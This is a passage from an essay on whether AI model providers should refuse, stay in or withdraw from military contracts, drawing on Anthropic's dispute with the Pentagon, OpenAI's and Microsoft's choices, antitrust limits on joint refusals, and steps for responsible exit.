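On a pessimistic reading, a refusal changes only the supplier, and much of the record fits this. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours, and AI-assisted targeting did not depend on Claude. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours, which works out to about 14 seconds per strike.

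But Anthropic's refusal covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, not that kind of planning. There is no public evidence of whether the Pentagon has used a rival's model for either purpose. The continued use of AI in targeting therefore isn't evidence that the refusal failed, though no one can show that it prevented an abuse.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions and wanted to keep supplying Claude, but the government ended the relationship, so the case is also not really an example of withdrawal. It mainly tests whether a provider can keep its limits when a powerful customer wants them removed. Anthropic lost the contract even though Claude was reportedly the only model on the military's classified systems in February, which is about as strong a technical position as a provider could have.

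Supporters of the refusal can point to its effect on others. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did groups of retired officers and 149 former judges. OpenAI published parts of its own contract and tightened the wording on surveillance within days. It might have done this anyway, but the dispute had drawn public interest to the wording. The lawsuits also put on the public record that Anthropic lacked visibility into the military's use of Claude.

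The legal precedent is less encouraging. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September ruling as holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many stop, the Pentagon will have achieved part of the wider boycott that Lin struck down. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller provider might not survive a similar dispute.

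The remaining argument for refusing is the provider's own responsibility, which it keeps even if a competitor would take the contract. If a provider is only linked to a harm and could reduce it by staying, it can reasonably consider how its replacement would be likely to behave. But if staying would mean contributing to torture or unlawful killings, the provider should withdraw even if it expects a rival to take over immediately.

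### Does staying preserve influence?

A provider that leaves can no longer ask questions, improve safeguards or threaten to leave. Its replacement may also care less about human rights. This is the best argument for staying, but a provider can easily misuse it to justify keeping almost any profitable contract.

Anthropic's experience gives little support to the idea that a provider has leverage over military operations. In more than a year of work with the Pentagon, it never saw how officers used Claude. Michael also held an executive's question about one operation against the company, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

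Microsoft suspended some services to an intelligence unit in Israel's defense ministry and kept supplying the rest of the ministry. It has published no evidence that staying changed how the Israeli military treats Palestinians' data, though staying might have had some effect in private.

Providers have had more success with contract wording. OpenAI got its stronger wording on surveillance while the Pentagon still needed a replacement for Claude. This suggests a provider has the most influence when the customer wants something it doesn't yet have. Anthropic regained some of that influence in April with Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

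The government also doesn't act as a single customer. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that in early September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A provider may find allies in one department while another is trying to exclude it. But none of this brought Claude back into Maven.

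A provider that keeps working with an integrator to preserve its influence should write down what it expects to change, by when, and how it will know. For example, it could plan to withhold its next model unless the integrator reports rejection rates for nominated targets by June. A board can check in June whether that plan worked, but it can't check a general claim that the provider does more good from the inside.

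### Could providers act together?

A customer would find it much harder to replace a provider that withdraws if every capable provider had the same limits. But the customer needs only one of them to drop its limits. If five providers each have a 90% chance of keeping a limit for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is only about 59%. Open-weight models make shared limits even less effective, because an army that has already downloaded one doesn't need the developer's agreement to use it.

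A formal pact could also be illegal. A company can normally refuse a customer on its own, but competitors who agree to refuse together may be organising an illegal boycott. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid higher fees. The lawyers argued that their boycott was political expression, but they stood to gain from it financially, and the Court treated it as price-fixing. Providers that jointly refused to support mass surveillance would have a better defence because they wouldn't be asking for more money, but they would still be competitors agreeing to withhold a product from a customer.

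The OECD recommends that companies build leverage together, but repeatedly adds that they must obey competition law. Companies can be sued even without a written agreement. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The allegations are unproven and concern a different subject, but a company lawyer would raise the case before a meeting on common limits for military customers.

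Providers can cooperate in safer ways. Each can set its own limits and publish them, so that the others know they would not be alone. Providers can contribute to standards through an open process that includes governments and human rights groups. American competition law also largely protects joint lobbying, so they can ask Congress together for rules they could not safely agree on among themselves. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, which would create common limits through their shared customer.

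Legislation would be the most effective solution because it can bind the agency as well as its suppliers. A law against using AI for mass domestic surveillance would apply whether the agency used Claude, a competitor's model or Nemotron on its own servers. It would also address the complaint that unelected executives are setting military policy. Its limits are mainly geographical, since an American statute wouldn't restrain a foreign army that buys an American model. A legislature may also permit something that violates human rights, and the provider would then have to decide for itself again.

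### How should a provider leave?

Most advice on responsible exit comes from supply chains, where the worry is that factory workers will lose their jobs when a clothing brand stops ordering. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Responsible reduction of business and exit* asks companies to assess the effect on human rights before they decide to leave. A model provider's exit could instead harm asylum seekers, if border officers rely on the model to understand them, or the people an air defence unit protects, if the unit uses the model to recognise incoming missiles.

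The replacement model might also be worse. If it mistranslates Arabic more often, the people whose messages it translates are harmed. The departing provider can reduce this risk by giving the integrator its test cases and a list of known errors to check the new model against.

Advance notice gives users time to adapt, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another supplier. But notice also prolongs the use that the provider objects to. The government's six-month phase-out kept Claude in Maven through the opening strikes on Iran. Anthropic had not objected to that kind of use, but a provider withdrawing because of unlawful strikes could hardly justify supporting targeting for another six months.

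The provider can partly avoid this conflict by ending different functions at different times. On the invented platform, it could stop target nomination at once and keep translation running for 90 days, if the integrator has kept the two functions separate. On a classified network, the provider may have to rely on the integrator to switch off the function, and should ask for written confirmation.

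Before access ends, the provider should also preserve its contracts, test results, support requests and correspondence as evidence, and ask the integrator to preserve the usage logs. Waiting is risky. In Microsoft's case, the Israeli recordings had apparently left its Dutch servers before it suspended any services. The provider should also keep a copy of the exact model version the end user had. An investigator may need to rerun the same prompt to find out whether the model could have produced a particular name or target, and a newer version might give a different answer.

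These records can endanger people if they contain the names of suspects or informants. An independent custodian could hold them under seal and delete them on a set date unless a court or investigator asks for them.

A provider that withdraws should check whether the same end user can get the model through someone else. An army that loses access through one integrator may be able to buy it from a second integrator or a cloud marketplace the same week. The provider needs to apply its decision to that end user across all its contracts and explain it publicly as far as secrecy allows. If it contributed to abuse before withdrawing, it still owes a remedy to the people harmed.
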